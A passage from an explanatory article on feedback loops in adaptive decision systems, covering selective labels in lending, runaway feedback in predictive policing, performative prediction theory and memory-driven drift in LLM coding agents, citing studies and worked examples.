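# Feedback Loops and Data Provenance in Adaptive Decision Policies

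## What is an adaptive decision policy, and how do its decisions become its training data?

An adaptive decision policy is a rule or model that chooses actions and changes after deployment in response to data from its own operation. Examples include a scoring model that a lender refits every few months to the loans it has granted, a program that picks the top article on a news site and adjusts to readers' clicks, and a coding assistant that keeps notes on past tasks and consults them on new ones. Each of these systems contains a feedback loop because the policy's decisions affect the data later used to update it.

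An adaptive policy improves through its feedback loop, but the loop is also a source of error. The policy's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed and can alter some of those outcomes. In some systems, they also influence which data enter the training set or what score the policy receives. As a result, a policy can get worse with each update while measurements from its own records improve.

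### One loan, followed through the loop

Suppose someone applies online for a small loan. The data the lender gathers about her form the context, x, which can be large. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) analysed loans made in Spain by a company called Monedo, which held 2,409 features on each application. A statistical model, which lenders call a scorecard, uses x to estimate the probability that the applicant will default. The lender approves the loan if the estimate is below a cut-off and refuses it otherwise. The approval or refusal is the action, a.

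The action probability, p, is how likely the policy was to choose the action it took. Under a plain cut-off, p is always 1 because the same x always leads to the same a. Other policies choose partly at random, so p matters for them. Suppose the lender follows the scorecard with probability 0.9 and otherwise tosses a fair coin. An applicant who passes the cut-off then gets a loan with probability 0.95, and one who fails it gets a loan with probability 0.05.

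The outcome, y, is recorded months later as 1 if she repays and 0 if she defaults. Monedo, for example, counted a loan as bad after at least three consecutive months of arrears. If the lender refused her, y stays blank, and the lender never finds out whether she would have repaid.

The lender now has a record of the decision, (x, a, p, y, v), where v is the version of the policy that made it. The first four entries follow the logging scheme that Agarwal, Bird and colleagues built at Microsoft and described in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016). The version label matters because one training set usually combines records from several versions. The lender fits a new scorecard to the records whose y it knows, then uses version v + 1 to decide on the next applicants.

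### Three forms of adaptation

The lender retrains periodically by waiting for outcomes, pooling the records, fitting a new model and replacing the old one. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated this process over 500 batches of applicants. After each batch, the simulation revealed repayment outcomes for the accepted applicants only, added those applicants to the pool and refitted the scorecard. The growing pool therefore consisted entirely of people whom an earlier scorecard had accepted.

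Continuous online learning shortens the cycle from months to minutes or less. The Microsoft system chose articles for the news site MSN, observed clicks and fed them to a learner that adjusted the live policy as data came in. Clicks on sensational headlines come quickly, so a learner that uses each outcome as soon as it arrives will favour "clickbait" for a while. Agarwal and colleagues therefore delayed every record by the same fixed time. Editors also sometimes locked a breaking story in place, overriding the policy's choice. Typical systems log only the override in such cases, so the record no longer shows what the policy chose.

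The newest form changes an agent's memory and leaves the model's parameters alone. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe the usual cycle for an agent built on a large language model. The agent receives a task, retrieves the most similar past tasks and what it did on them, and adds these to its prompt as examples. It then produces an output, which may go into memory. The more similar the new task is to the retrieved one, the more similar the new output is to the old one. A stored mistake can therefore recur in the next similar task and enter memory again as another example. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that storing records makes an agent adaptive only if its later behaviour draws on them.

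Such systems are in everyday use. Agents in GitHub's Copilot product can record facts about a codebase while they work, for instance that a version number must match in three files, and other Copilot agents read these notes in later sessions (GitHub, 2026). In a randomised comparison, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. GitHub turned memory on by default for individual paying users in March 2026, according to its *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

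The same notation covers all three forms.

| Symbol | Lender | News site | Coding agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, context | applicant's data | reader's location and browsing history | the task and the code it concerns |
| a, action | approve or refuse | article shown at the top | code or review comment produced |
| p, action probability | 1 under a plain cut-off | set by the site's randomisation | chance of that output when the model generates text |
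| y, outcome | repaid or not | click or no click | change merged or not |
| v, policy version | the current scorecard | the learner's current state | the model plus the contents of its memory |

The last cell implies that an agent becomes a new policy version every time its memory changes, even if its model has not changed in a year.

### Why a random test split misses the fault

Ordinary supervised learning fits a model to examples with known answers. It assumes that the examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution P, that future cases will also come from P, and that the model does not influence P. It also assumes what Agarwal and colleagues call full feedback. Once we know that a photograph shows a dog, we can grade any guess about it, including guesses the model never made. A decision policy gets partial feedback, because it observes the outcome of the action it took but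 not the outcomes of the alternatives.

Under the supervised assumptions, we can estimate a model's error on future cases by holding out a random part of the data, training on the rest, and measuring the average error on the held-out part, which is also a sample from P. In the lending loop, however, the usable records come from P(x, y | a = approve), the distribution of people whom earlier versions approved. Both parts of a random split follow this distribution, which differs from that of future applicants, so the held-out error is a biased estimate of the error on those applicants. Collecting more records of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

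A small example in Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, shows how far this can go. Every applicant in it would repay. Nine in ten have the feature x = −1 and one in ten has x = 1. The scorecard has a single adjustable number θ, between 0 and a limit B. It approves anyone for whom θx is at least 0, and it puts the probability of repayment at 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). Training minimises the log loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what actually happened. With everybody's outcome in view, the average loss is

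0.9 · log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^(−θ)).

This rises with θ, so the best value is θ = 0, at which the lender approves everyone. But suppose the deployed θ is slightly above 0. The lender now refuses everyone with x = −1 and observes only the applicants with x = 1, all of whom repay. The loss on those records is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ grows, so retraining raises θ to B. With B = 5, the loss is about 0.007 on both the training and test halves of the lender's records. On the whole population it is about 4.5, against 0.69 for θ = 0. The lender rejects nine in ten good customers on the basis of a nearly perfect test result, although its decisions changed nobody's behaviour. The example proves that the gap between the loss on the lender's records and the loss on the population can be as wide as the range of possible models, but the scorecard is deliberately crude, so the example doesn't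 show how wide the gap usually is.

For that we need outcomes from outside the loop, which lenders rarely have. In the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on accepted applicants put the share of bad loans among the scorecard's preferred customers at about 1.4%, but on a representative sample it was about 21%. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it had granted in the normal way. Part of that difference arose because the old scorecard screened out riskier applicants. It is more informative to compare the performance estimated from accepted loans with the performance on the random sample. The estimates of the bad-loan share were off by about 3.6 percentage points, far less than in the simulation. The estimates of how well the scorecard ranked good borrowers above bad ones were off by 0.12 on a scale where 0.5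 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is a serious error for anyone choosing between two scorecards.

### Direct loops, hidden loops and a classification

Engineers ran into these problems before there was much theory about them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to list the maintenance problems that build up around live models, including feedback loops. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, as the scorecard does. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one program might choose the products on a web page and another the reviews beside them, so that a change in either affects the clicks the other learns from. The systems can also belong to different companies, as when the trading models of two investment firms influence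 each other through the market.

Hidden loops are harder to detect because each system's records may not contain the other's decisions. Sculley and colleagues add that any loop is harder to detect when it works gradually, as can happen when updates are infrequent. Retraining only once a year therefore does not make a lender safer. As remedies, Sculley and colleagues suggested randomising some decisions or isolating part of the data from the model's influence.

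Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, later sorted the loops by the part of the process that the decision affects, and checked the scheme against 27 papers. All five of their types can occur in lending:

- In a sampling loop, the decision changes who applies. A group that meets many refusals may stop asking.
- In an individual loop, it changes the person, for instance her real ability to repay.
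- In a feature loop, it changes only what the lender can measure about her. Her credit score rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default.
- In an ML model loop, it changes which records reach the training set, because only approved loans produce outcomes. Predictive policing has the same structure, since police register crime where they patrol.
- In an outcome loop, it changes the outcome itself. A high-risk rating brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This is a case of performativity, the effect of a prediction on the thing it was meant to predict.

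Several of these loops can run at once, and not all of them do harm. Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops can "perpetuate, reinforce, or even reduce" bias, and they simulated a video platform with 1,000 users in two groups to show it. In one run, both groups were equally interested in a video, but the platform's data understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A feature loop removed the error over 50,000 steps as new clicks replaced the bad measurements. This worked because the simulation assumed that each new click measured interest accurately. If new data carry the same distortion as the old, the loop cannot correct it. In another run, with a sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and the second group shrank from 504 users to 89.

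### Why freezing the policy is not free

An operator worried by these problems could stop updating the policy, but conditions would keep changing. Agarwal and colleagues note that models for recommendation, ranking and spam detection become obsolete without new data. At MSN, a breaking story could shift readers' interests all at once, and a recession can similarly make a scorecard outdated. A frozen policy also continues to influence people, because it still approves and refuses applicants.

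Xiong and colleagues measured how keeping an agent's memory fixed affects its performance. Most of their agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old and weak model. One agent answered clinicians' questions from hospital records. With a fixed memory of 100 examples, it got 16.9% right. When it stored everything it did, its score fell to 13.0%. When it stored only outputs that matched the known correct answer, it reached 38.9%. A driving agent's scores followed the same order (40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9%), while the differences were small for an agent that detected network attacks. The best results depended on known correct answers, which a deployed agent does not have. When another language model judged what to store, the hospital agent scored 31.4%, still better than with fixed memory, but the driving agent scored 37.0%, which was worse.

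The problem persists in newer models. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Hippo* that a memory that only accumulates helps an agent at first but later makes it perform worse than an agent with no memory. This is partly because an agent can reach a correct result through faulty reasoning and then keep that reasoning as a lesson. Their method compares several attempts at each task and merges or deletes old lessons. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on a set of web tasks from 64.2% to 72.9%. In these experiments, selective updating worked better than either freezing or learning from everything, provided the selection was good.

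### Tools for governing updates

Selecting data well requires knowing its provenance, the record of where it came from, who or what produced it, and what has happened to it since. For a loan, provenance would show whether a "repaid" entry reflects actual payments or another model's guess. In Copilot's memory, each fact about a codebase is stored with citations to the lines of code that support it.

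An eligibility criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, that says whether a record may be used to update the policy. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot creates facts about a codebase only in response to actions by people with permission to change that code. It also checks a fact's citations against the current code before using the fact, and deletes facts that go unused for 28 days. The check matters because facts can come from proposed changes that the developers later rejected. When GitHub planted false memories with bad citations, its agents caught the contradiction in every test case.

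An update gate is a test that a changed policy must pass before it replaces the current one. For its gate, a lender could compare the old and new scorecards on randomly approved loans like Monedo's, to avoid the filtered pool described above.

An audit trail is a protected, ordered record that links data, updates, approvals and deployed versions so that others can reconstruct what happened. If version v turns out to have refused good applicants, an investigator should be able to use the trail to find the records that influenced v and the person who approved its release.

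## What goes wrong when a policy sees outcomes only where it acted?

Under selective observation, only some of a policy's possible actions reveal an outcome. The lender in the previous section saw no outcomes for the people it refused, and a police force sees none for the districts it does not patrol. Policing is easier to analyse because a small mathematical model can contain the whole feedback loop. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) built such a model from an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

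### The urn

Suppose a precinct has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each morning the precinct draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. The officer discovers a crime with probability λA on a visit to A and λB on a visit to B. If the officer discovers a crime, the precinct adds another ball of that district's colour; otherwise the urn stays the same.

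The share of A balls is therefore both the policy's current estimate of A's share of crime and the probability that the patrol goes to A tomorrow. Ensign and colleagues count the policy as successful if each district's share of patrols ends up equal to its share of crime.

When crime rates are equal and A holds a share s of the balls, the next ball to enter the urn is an A ball with probability s, so on average the share stays where it is rather than moving towards one half. In the long run it settles at a random value drawn from the distribution Beta(nA, nB), where nA and nB are the starting counts. The density at x is proportional to x^(nA−1) · (1−x)^(nB−1). With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one of two identical districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. A long history makes the final share less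 random but no more accurate, so an urn that starts with 609 and 379 balls will settle close to 62% for the first district even if both districts have the same amount of crime.

Now let the rates differ slightly, at 10% in A and 11% in B. The next ball to enter is a B ball with probability

nB·λB / (nA·λA + nB·λB).

From an even start this is 52.4%, which happens to be B's correct share. But the odds that a new ball is B are always 1.1 times the ratio of B to A balls in the urn, so once B holds 52.4% of the balls, the next one is B with probability 54.8%. The mix can settle only at all A or all B, and only all B is stable. Ensign and colleagues used a theorem by Henrik Renlund to prove that B's share goes to 100% with probability 1.

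The theorem describes the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. If the urn never discards a ball, the odds on B grow only as the tenth root of the number of A balls. An urn with many balls and an even start would need its A balls to multiply more than three-billion-fold before B held 90%. With rates this close, a real police force would mostly see its starting counts persist. It would concentrate on one district within a few years only if the gap between the rates were wider or its policy discarded old records.

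### Filtering what the patrol discovers

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding a share of each district's incidents equal to the share of days the patrol spends there. Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10%, and the patrol goes to A on 900 days out of 1,000 and to B on the other 100. It discovers about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of the incidents from A and 10% of those from B leaves 9 from each. If B's rate were 11%, the counts would be 9 and 9.9, which matches the ratio of the crime rates.

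In the urn, the filter is a second draw. After a discovery, the precinct draws again and adds the new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. It therefore adds an A ball with probability s · λA · (1−s) and a B ball with probability (1−s) · λB · s. Both probabilities contain the factor s(1−s), so new balls arrive in the ratio λA to λB regardless of where the patrols have gone.

The filter is wasteful because it discards 82 of the 100 records in the example. A lender or a police force could instead keep every record and weight it by the inverse of the action probability. Neither method helps with a district that the patrol never visits, because that district has no records.

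Incidents that residents report need different treatment because calls come in from both districts every day, regardless of where the officer patrols. If the precinct dropped 90% of the calls from A because it patrols A heavily, A would look quieter than it is. Ensign and colleagues therefore filter only the discovered incidents. They also give full weight to calls from the district without a patrol, since calls are the only evidence from there that day.

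Adding reports without the filter weakens the loop but does not remove it. Reports add balls in the right proportion every day, which keeps the urn away from the extremes, while discoveries still add extra balls only where the patrol went. Give discoveries a weight w and reports a weight 1−w, and suppose that both occur at the true crime rates. A's share x then settles where it equals A's share of the incoming balls:

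x = [w·x·λA + (1−w)·λA] / [w·x·λA + w·(1−x)·λB + (1−w)·(λA + λB)].

With crime rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, B ends up with 53.6% of the patrols, which is far better than 100% but still above the correct 52.4%. The error disappears if the precinct ignores discoveries (w = 0). It also disappears if the two districts have the same crime rate, but then the precinct has little need for a predictive system.

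### Drug crime in Oakland

Ensign and colleagues tested the model on realistic numbers, using data and code from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). That paper compared the Oakland police's drug arrests for 2010 with an estimate of where drug users lived, derived from a national health survey and a synthetic population of the city. The estimated rate of drug use was roughly even across Oakland, but arrests clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (HRDAG, 2016), a summary of the work by one of its authors, states the comparison's assumption that people commit drug crimes where they live.

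Lum and Isaac then fed the police records to the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm, adapted from earthquake science, predicts a district's crime rate by adding a constant background rate to a boost from every past incident, and each boost fades with time as the risk of aftershocks does. For 2011, it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that a targeted patrol would find 20% more crime than the records showed, and they added those crimes to the data for later days. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and untargeted districts grew larger than it had with the original records.

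For the urn, Ensign and colleagues used the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents and a third chosen at random. Each district started with one ball per recorded incident (609, 379 and 7). The daily crime rates, which came from the drug-use estimates, were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to mimic a system that trains on recent data. They simulated each pair of districts 1,000 times, for 1,000 simulated days per run.

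| Share of patrols for the district with the most records | Against the second district | Against the random district |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balls | 609 and 379 | 609 and 7 |
| Correct share | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Discovered incidents only, no filter | goes to 100% | goes to 100% |
| Discovered and reported, equal weight, no filter | about 60% | about 66% |
| Either kind of data, with the correction | close to correct | close to correct |

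The figures for mixed data follow from the equation above, and the simulation also settled on shares that were modestly wrong. With the correction, even the urn that started at 609 to 7 moved towards the right answer.

Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of patrols 300 times, retraining PredPol's algorithm daily on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the filter, its patrol allocations swung widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct shares, even when the data included many reported incidents. Adding the filter made them fluctuate noisily around the correct shares. The filter changes only the algorithm's input data, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's code.

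Both studies show how an algorithm like PredPol's behaves when the patrols it directs supply its data, but neither shows what PredPol did in a working police department. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated the software, noted that Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm on Oakland's records and had no actual PredPol predictions to examine.

The correction also assumes that reported and discovered incidents track true crime, which fails in practice. Ensign and colleagues concede that reporting varies by area and by type of crime, and that their remedies might not work without this assumption. If districts A and B have equal crime but people in A call the police half as often, a policy that learns only from calls will send A a third of the patrols, even with no feedback. The filter cannot correct this, because the data are distorted before any patrol is sent. In a simulation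 of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, models trained on victims' reports predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the real crime rate.

### Baltimore: the loop depends on the system and the data

A model with two districts and one officer leaves out a lot. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used Baltimore's crime records to simulate a whole city. They compared PredPol's algorithm with the older practice of hot-spot policing, which smooths past crimes into a density map and sends officers to the peaks. One version of the map used the last month of data and another used a year or more.

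Each simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. If k officers were in a neighbourhood, they detected each crime there with probability 1 − 0.5^k, so on average one officer detected half the crimes and two detected three quarters. Detected crimes were added to the data used to allocate officers the next day. Semsar and colleagues varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the data (all crimes or aggravated assaults only) and whether residents reported crimes (never, or with probability 0.4). They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times.

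All three systems developed feedback loops, including the hot-spot maps that predictive policing was supposed to improve on. They differed in average performance and in how fast they got worse. Over the whole period, police detected the largest share of crimes under PredPol in seven of the eight settings, and the gap in average police share between mostly Black and mostly white neighbourhoods was smallest under PredPol in five. Yet PredPol's spread of officers across neighbourhoods became more unequal in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the long-memory map. By the last day, the long-memory map had the highest detection rate in six settings. This fits the urn, where a large stock of old balls dilutes each new one. A city that ran a short trial would probably choose PredPol and might regret it later, although 300 days are too few to tell whether the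 ranking would really reverse.

The direction of the bias depended on the data. When PredPol's algorithm received only aggravated assaults, its allocations drifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it received all crimes, they drifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, though Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. In some settings the racial gap narrowed for a time, because officers were moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's. Semsar and colleagues suspect that the gap would have widened again in the opposite direction once allocations had passed equality. The Oakland result therefore doesn't establish whom these systems target in general, because a loop amplifies existing differences in recorded crime between places, and those differences vary by city and type of crime.

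The study has the same weakness as the urn. It treats the recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened and gives every neighbourhood the same reporting probability, so it cannot show the effect of unequal reporting. It also holds crime fixed, although real patrols may deter or displace it.

### Lenders and judges

A lender doesn't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, just as police don't observe crime in a district they don't patrol. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) covers the general case, in which someone's decision determines whether the outcome, or label, exists in the data. For example, a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back for trial.

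A policy can leave most outcomes unobserved. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled the 390,644 applications that LendingClub, an American lending platform, received in 2012. The platform made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. The other 337,277 applicants have no repayment outcome. The default rate among all applicants would be 2.2% if every one of them would have repaid, and 88.6% if none would have. Narrowing that range requires assumptions beyond what the records show.

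*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers under two conditions. First, outcomes must be missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded data, those approved and those refused would have repaid equally often. Second, there must be overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant has some chance of either decision. A lender that strictly follows its scorecard meets the first condition, since nothing outside the recorded data affects the decision, but breaks the second, because applicants below the cut-off have no chance of a loan. A judge is more likely to break the first, by reacting to something in the courtroom that isn't in the recorded data.

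Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solve this problem for judges with a method they call contraction. It needs several judges who differ in leniency and receive cases at random. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a stricter one releases 800. An analyst takes the 900 whose outcomes are known, uses the algorithm to rank them by risk, and removes the 100 riskiest. The analyst then counts the failures among the remaining 800 to find how many the algorithm would have allowed at the stricter judge's release rate. The analyst does not have to guess any unseen outcomes, because the method only moves people from release to detention. It cannot assess a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. It also cannot help a lender that has only ever applied one cut-off, because that lender has no more lenient decisions to start from.

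### Reject inference

Lenders have long used statistical methods, known as reject inference, to make up for the missing outcomes of refused applicants. The crudest method labels every refused applicant as a defaulter. Another scores refused applicants with the existing scorecard and labels them good or bad according to a threshold, which may copy the scorecard's mistakes into the new training data. A third, parcelling, sorts them into bands by score and assigns each band a higher default rate than its accepted applicants had. Reweighting gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, but it still leaves out the kinds of people the lender never accepts.

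Kozodoi and colleagues tested these methods and one of their own, which labels only selected refused applicants. In their simulation, their method recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to selective observation, and it helped only when the lender accepted fewer than a fifth of applicants. The Heckman model, a classical alternative that estimates the approval decision and the repayment outcome together, did better only when staff overrode more than 20% of the scorecard's decisions for reasons not recorded in the data. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference has "modest potential" to improve scorecards.

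Accounting for refused applicants worked better for evaluating a scorecard than for training one. The evaluation method fills in the refused applicants' outcomes at random, according to a prior estimate of each person's risk, and then computes the performance measure. It repeats this many times and averages the results. On the Spanish loans, the typical error in estimating how well a scorecard ranked borrowers fell from 0.12 to 0.01. The estimate depends on the prior, but in the simulation even a badly distorted prior gave better estimates than ignoring the refused applicants.

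The problem is harder when the decision may have depended on something the data don't contain. Statisticians then look for a shadow variable, a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but had no direct influence on the decision. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined a published analysis he had co-authored. A German bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The analysis had used the applicant's months at the current address as its shadow variable because this had no detectable effect on acceptance. Bücker found that it had no detectable effect on default either, so it supplied almost no information. The original estimate implied that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for an applicant who would repay as for one with the same recorded data who would default. The data were compatible with ratios from 1.6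 to about 630,000, and Bücker does not claim the usual 95% reliability even for that range.

He also proved that shadow variables are hard to find because of how lenders build scorecards, not because of bad luck. If a lender builds the best score it can from the recorded characteristics and decides by that score, any characteristic that helps the score predict default must affect the decision. So a better scorecard leaves less chance of finding a shadow variable. An analyst may still find one where the scorecard could not use the information, for instance where risk is high at both ends of a scale but the score can only rise or fall along it. An analyst may also find one when studying a different outcome or population from the one the lender modelled.

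Another response is to accept the uncertainty and limit the harm. Valdrighi and colleagues, whose example in the previous section ended with nine in ten good customers refused, propose keeping the refused applicants in the training data with a range for each one's probability of repayment. Retraining then minimises an upper bound on the loss over those ranges. They proved that for a standard linear scorecard, one such update differs from the update with full information by at most

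(R/γ) · E[(1 − O) · (u − l)].

Here O is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a refused one, l and u are the ends of the range, R limits the size of the applicants' data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves. The expectation E averages over all applicants, so the bound grows with the share refused and with how little the lender knows about them. If the lender knows nothing about them, u − l is 1 for everyone it refuses, and the bound may be too loose to be useful.

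### Approving some applicants on purpose

A lender that relies on its usual measures may not notice that it needs any of this. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) used loan data from Taiwan, China and the United States to simulate a bank that starts with a representative set of customers and then retrains its model on the customers it accepts. Such a bank finds out when it has accepted a bad customer but not when it has refused a good one. Precision and recall, two standard measures of a classifier, improved over time and accuracy fell only slightly, so the system appeared to be getting better while its data became more biased.

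Reject inference can add to the confusion. In a follow-up, *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) compared it with approving a fraction of the applicants the model would refuse and observing their outcomes. Accuracy was highest when the bank approved none of these applicants, but the quality of the model's refusals improved when it approved some. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* also reports a trade-off between standard predictive accuracy and a measure designed for reject inference. A lender that tunes its system for accuracy may therefore stop collecting the data that would reveal its mistakes.

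In the experiments by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, approving 2–5% of the refused applicants was enough to reveal how severe the loop was, at almost no cost. It might cost a real lender more. Two thirds of the loans that Monedo approved at random went bad, and that sample included people it would have accepted anyway. At the same failure rate, a lender that refuses 1,000 people and then approves 5% of them would get about 33 defaults and 17 repaid loans as its only direct evidence about the people it turns away.

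## What goes wrong when decisions change the outcomes themselves?

A lender that approved every applicant would see whether each one repaid, which would eliminate the problem of selective observation. Its records could still be misleading because of performativity, meaning that its decisions can change the outcomes it is trying to predict. For example, charging a higher interest rate to applicants rated risky can make them more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*.

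### Risk on data that the model produces

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a model. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution of ordinary supervised learning with D(θ), the distribution of cases that arises when people act on the predictions of model θ. The distribution map is the rule that assigns a distribution to each model. A lender doesn't know this map and sees only the data from the models it has deployed.

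The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here z is a case, with its context and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases, but retraining takes only the first effect into account. It treats the latest data as given and picks the model that fits them best:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ(t)).

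Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its deployment produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A stable model may not be optimal, so a lender can't conclude that its scorecard is the best one just because retraining no longer changes it.

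### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which we can put in lending terms. Let x be 1 for applicants with a steady job and −1 for the others. The model predicts repayment with probability 1/2 + θx, while the actual probability is

1/2 + μx + εθx.

The base effect μ is the job's own contribution. The performative effect ε is how strongly the prediction alters the outcome, for instance through the interest rate. Let both be 0.2, and let the loss be the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome.

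The best fit to the data from model θ is μ + εθ. Starting from θ = 0, which gives everyone a probability of one half, retraining produces 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, x = 1 | Actual repayment, x = 1 | Actual repayment, x = −1 | Performative risk |
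|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0.25 |
| After one retraining | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 23.3% | 0.1833 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, since 75% of the applicants it gives a 75% chance of repaying do repay. The optimal model is overconfident but has a lower loss. Squared loss is the sum of miscalibration and the unpredictability of the outcomes. Moving from the stable to the optimal model adds 0.0044 of miscalibration but removes 0.0086 of unpredictability, because more extreme predictions push repayment rates further from 50%. If the lender then retrained the optimal model, θ would fall to 0.267, and further retraining would move it back towards 0.25.

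An optimal model in this sense may be bad for the people it scores. Applicants without a steady job repay less often under the optimal model than under any other model in the table. The optimal model reduces loss partly by making their defaults easier to predict.

### When retraining settles

In the coin example, each round of retraining cuts the distance to the stable model to a fifth. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

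ε < γ/β.

In this general condition, ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, which means that changing the parameters by a distance d shifts the distribution by at most εd. The size of the shift is the average distance the cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ sets a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance between two candidate models by at most εβ/γ, so they move closer together if that number is below 1. Any stable model is then also within a distance proportional to ε/γ of any optimal one.

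If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is always 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and always 1 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 produces outcomes of 1. Retraining on those outcomes gives a model that predicts 1, which produces outcomes of 0. Retraining alternates between these two models forever, and both have a squared loss of 1, the worst possible. No stable model exists, although θ = 1/2 is optimal with a loss of 1/4.

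Such jumps occur wherever an institution acts on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which offer help to students whose predicted probability of graduating is below a cut-off. Students' actual chances of graduating change abruptly at that cut-off.

The condition can be stricter than necessary for a particular dataset. Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining on credit records from 18,357 people. In response to the model, people could adjust three of their ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, but their actual repayment stayed the same. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the sensitivity, ε, was small and diverged when it was large, but only ε = 0.01 met the theoretical condition.

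Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model in the difficult cases is hard in general, even with cleverer methods than retraining. Once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, by a margin that depends on the precision required, the problem is PPAD-complete. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result holds even for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any method needs exponentially many rounds of fitting a model to the data it has produced. These results concern the hardest instances and don't show how often a real lender or hospital would face one.

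Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by using a random mixture of models instead of a single one. They consider online algorithms with low regret, where regret is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. After an algorithm has deployed T models, an operator can pick one of them at random for each new case. They prove that this mixture is stable to within the regret divided by T, no matter how people respond to predictions. For many standard algorithms, this bound shrinks to zero as T grows.

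In the alternating example, retraining on all outcomes so far, instead of only the latest batch, is enough to make the models converge to 1/2. Starting from 0, they are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. Outcomes of 0 and 1 become equally common, and the average loss approaches 1/4. The guarantee is still limited, because it compares models only on the data that the mixture produced, and a different model might have produced better outcomes. A hospital that drew its model at random could also give two similar patients different predictions.

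### What retraining selects for

Convergence theorems don't by themselves reveal which patterns survive in the model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies this by splitting the average outcome for a case x into two parts:

c · q(x) + k · f(x).

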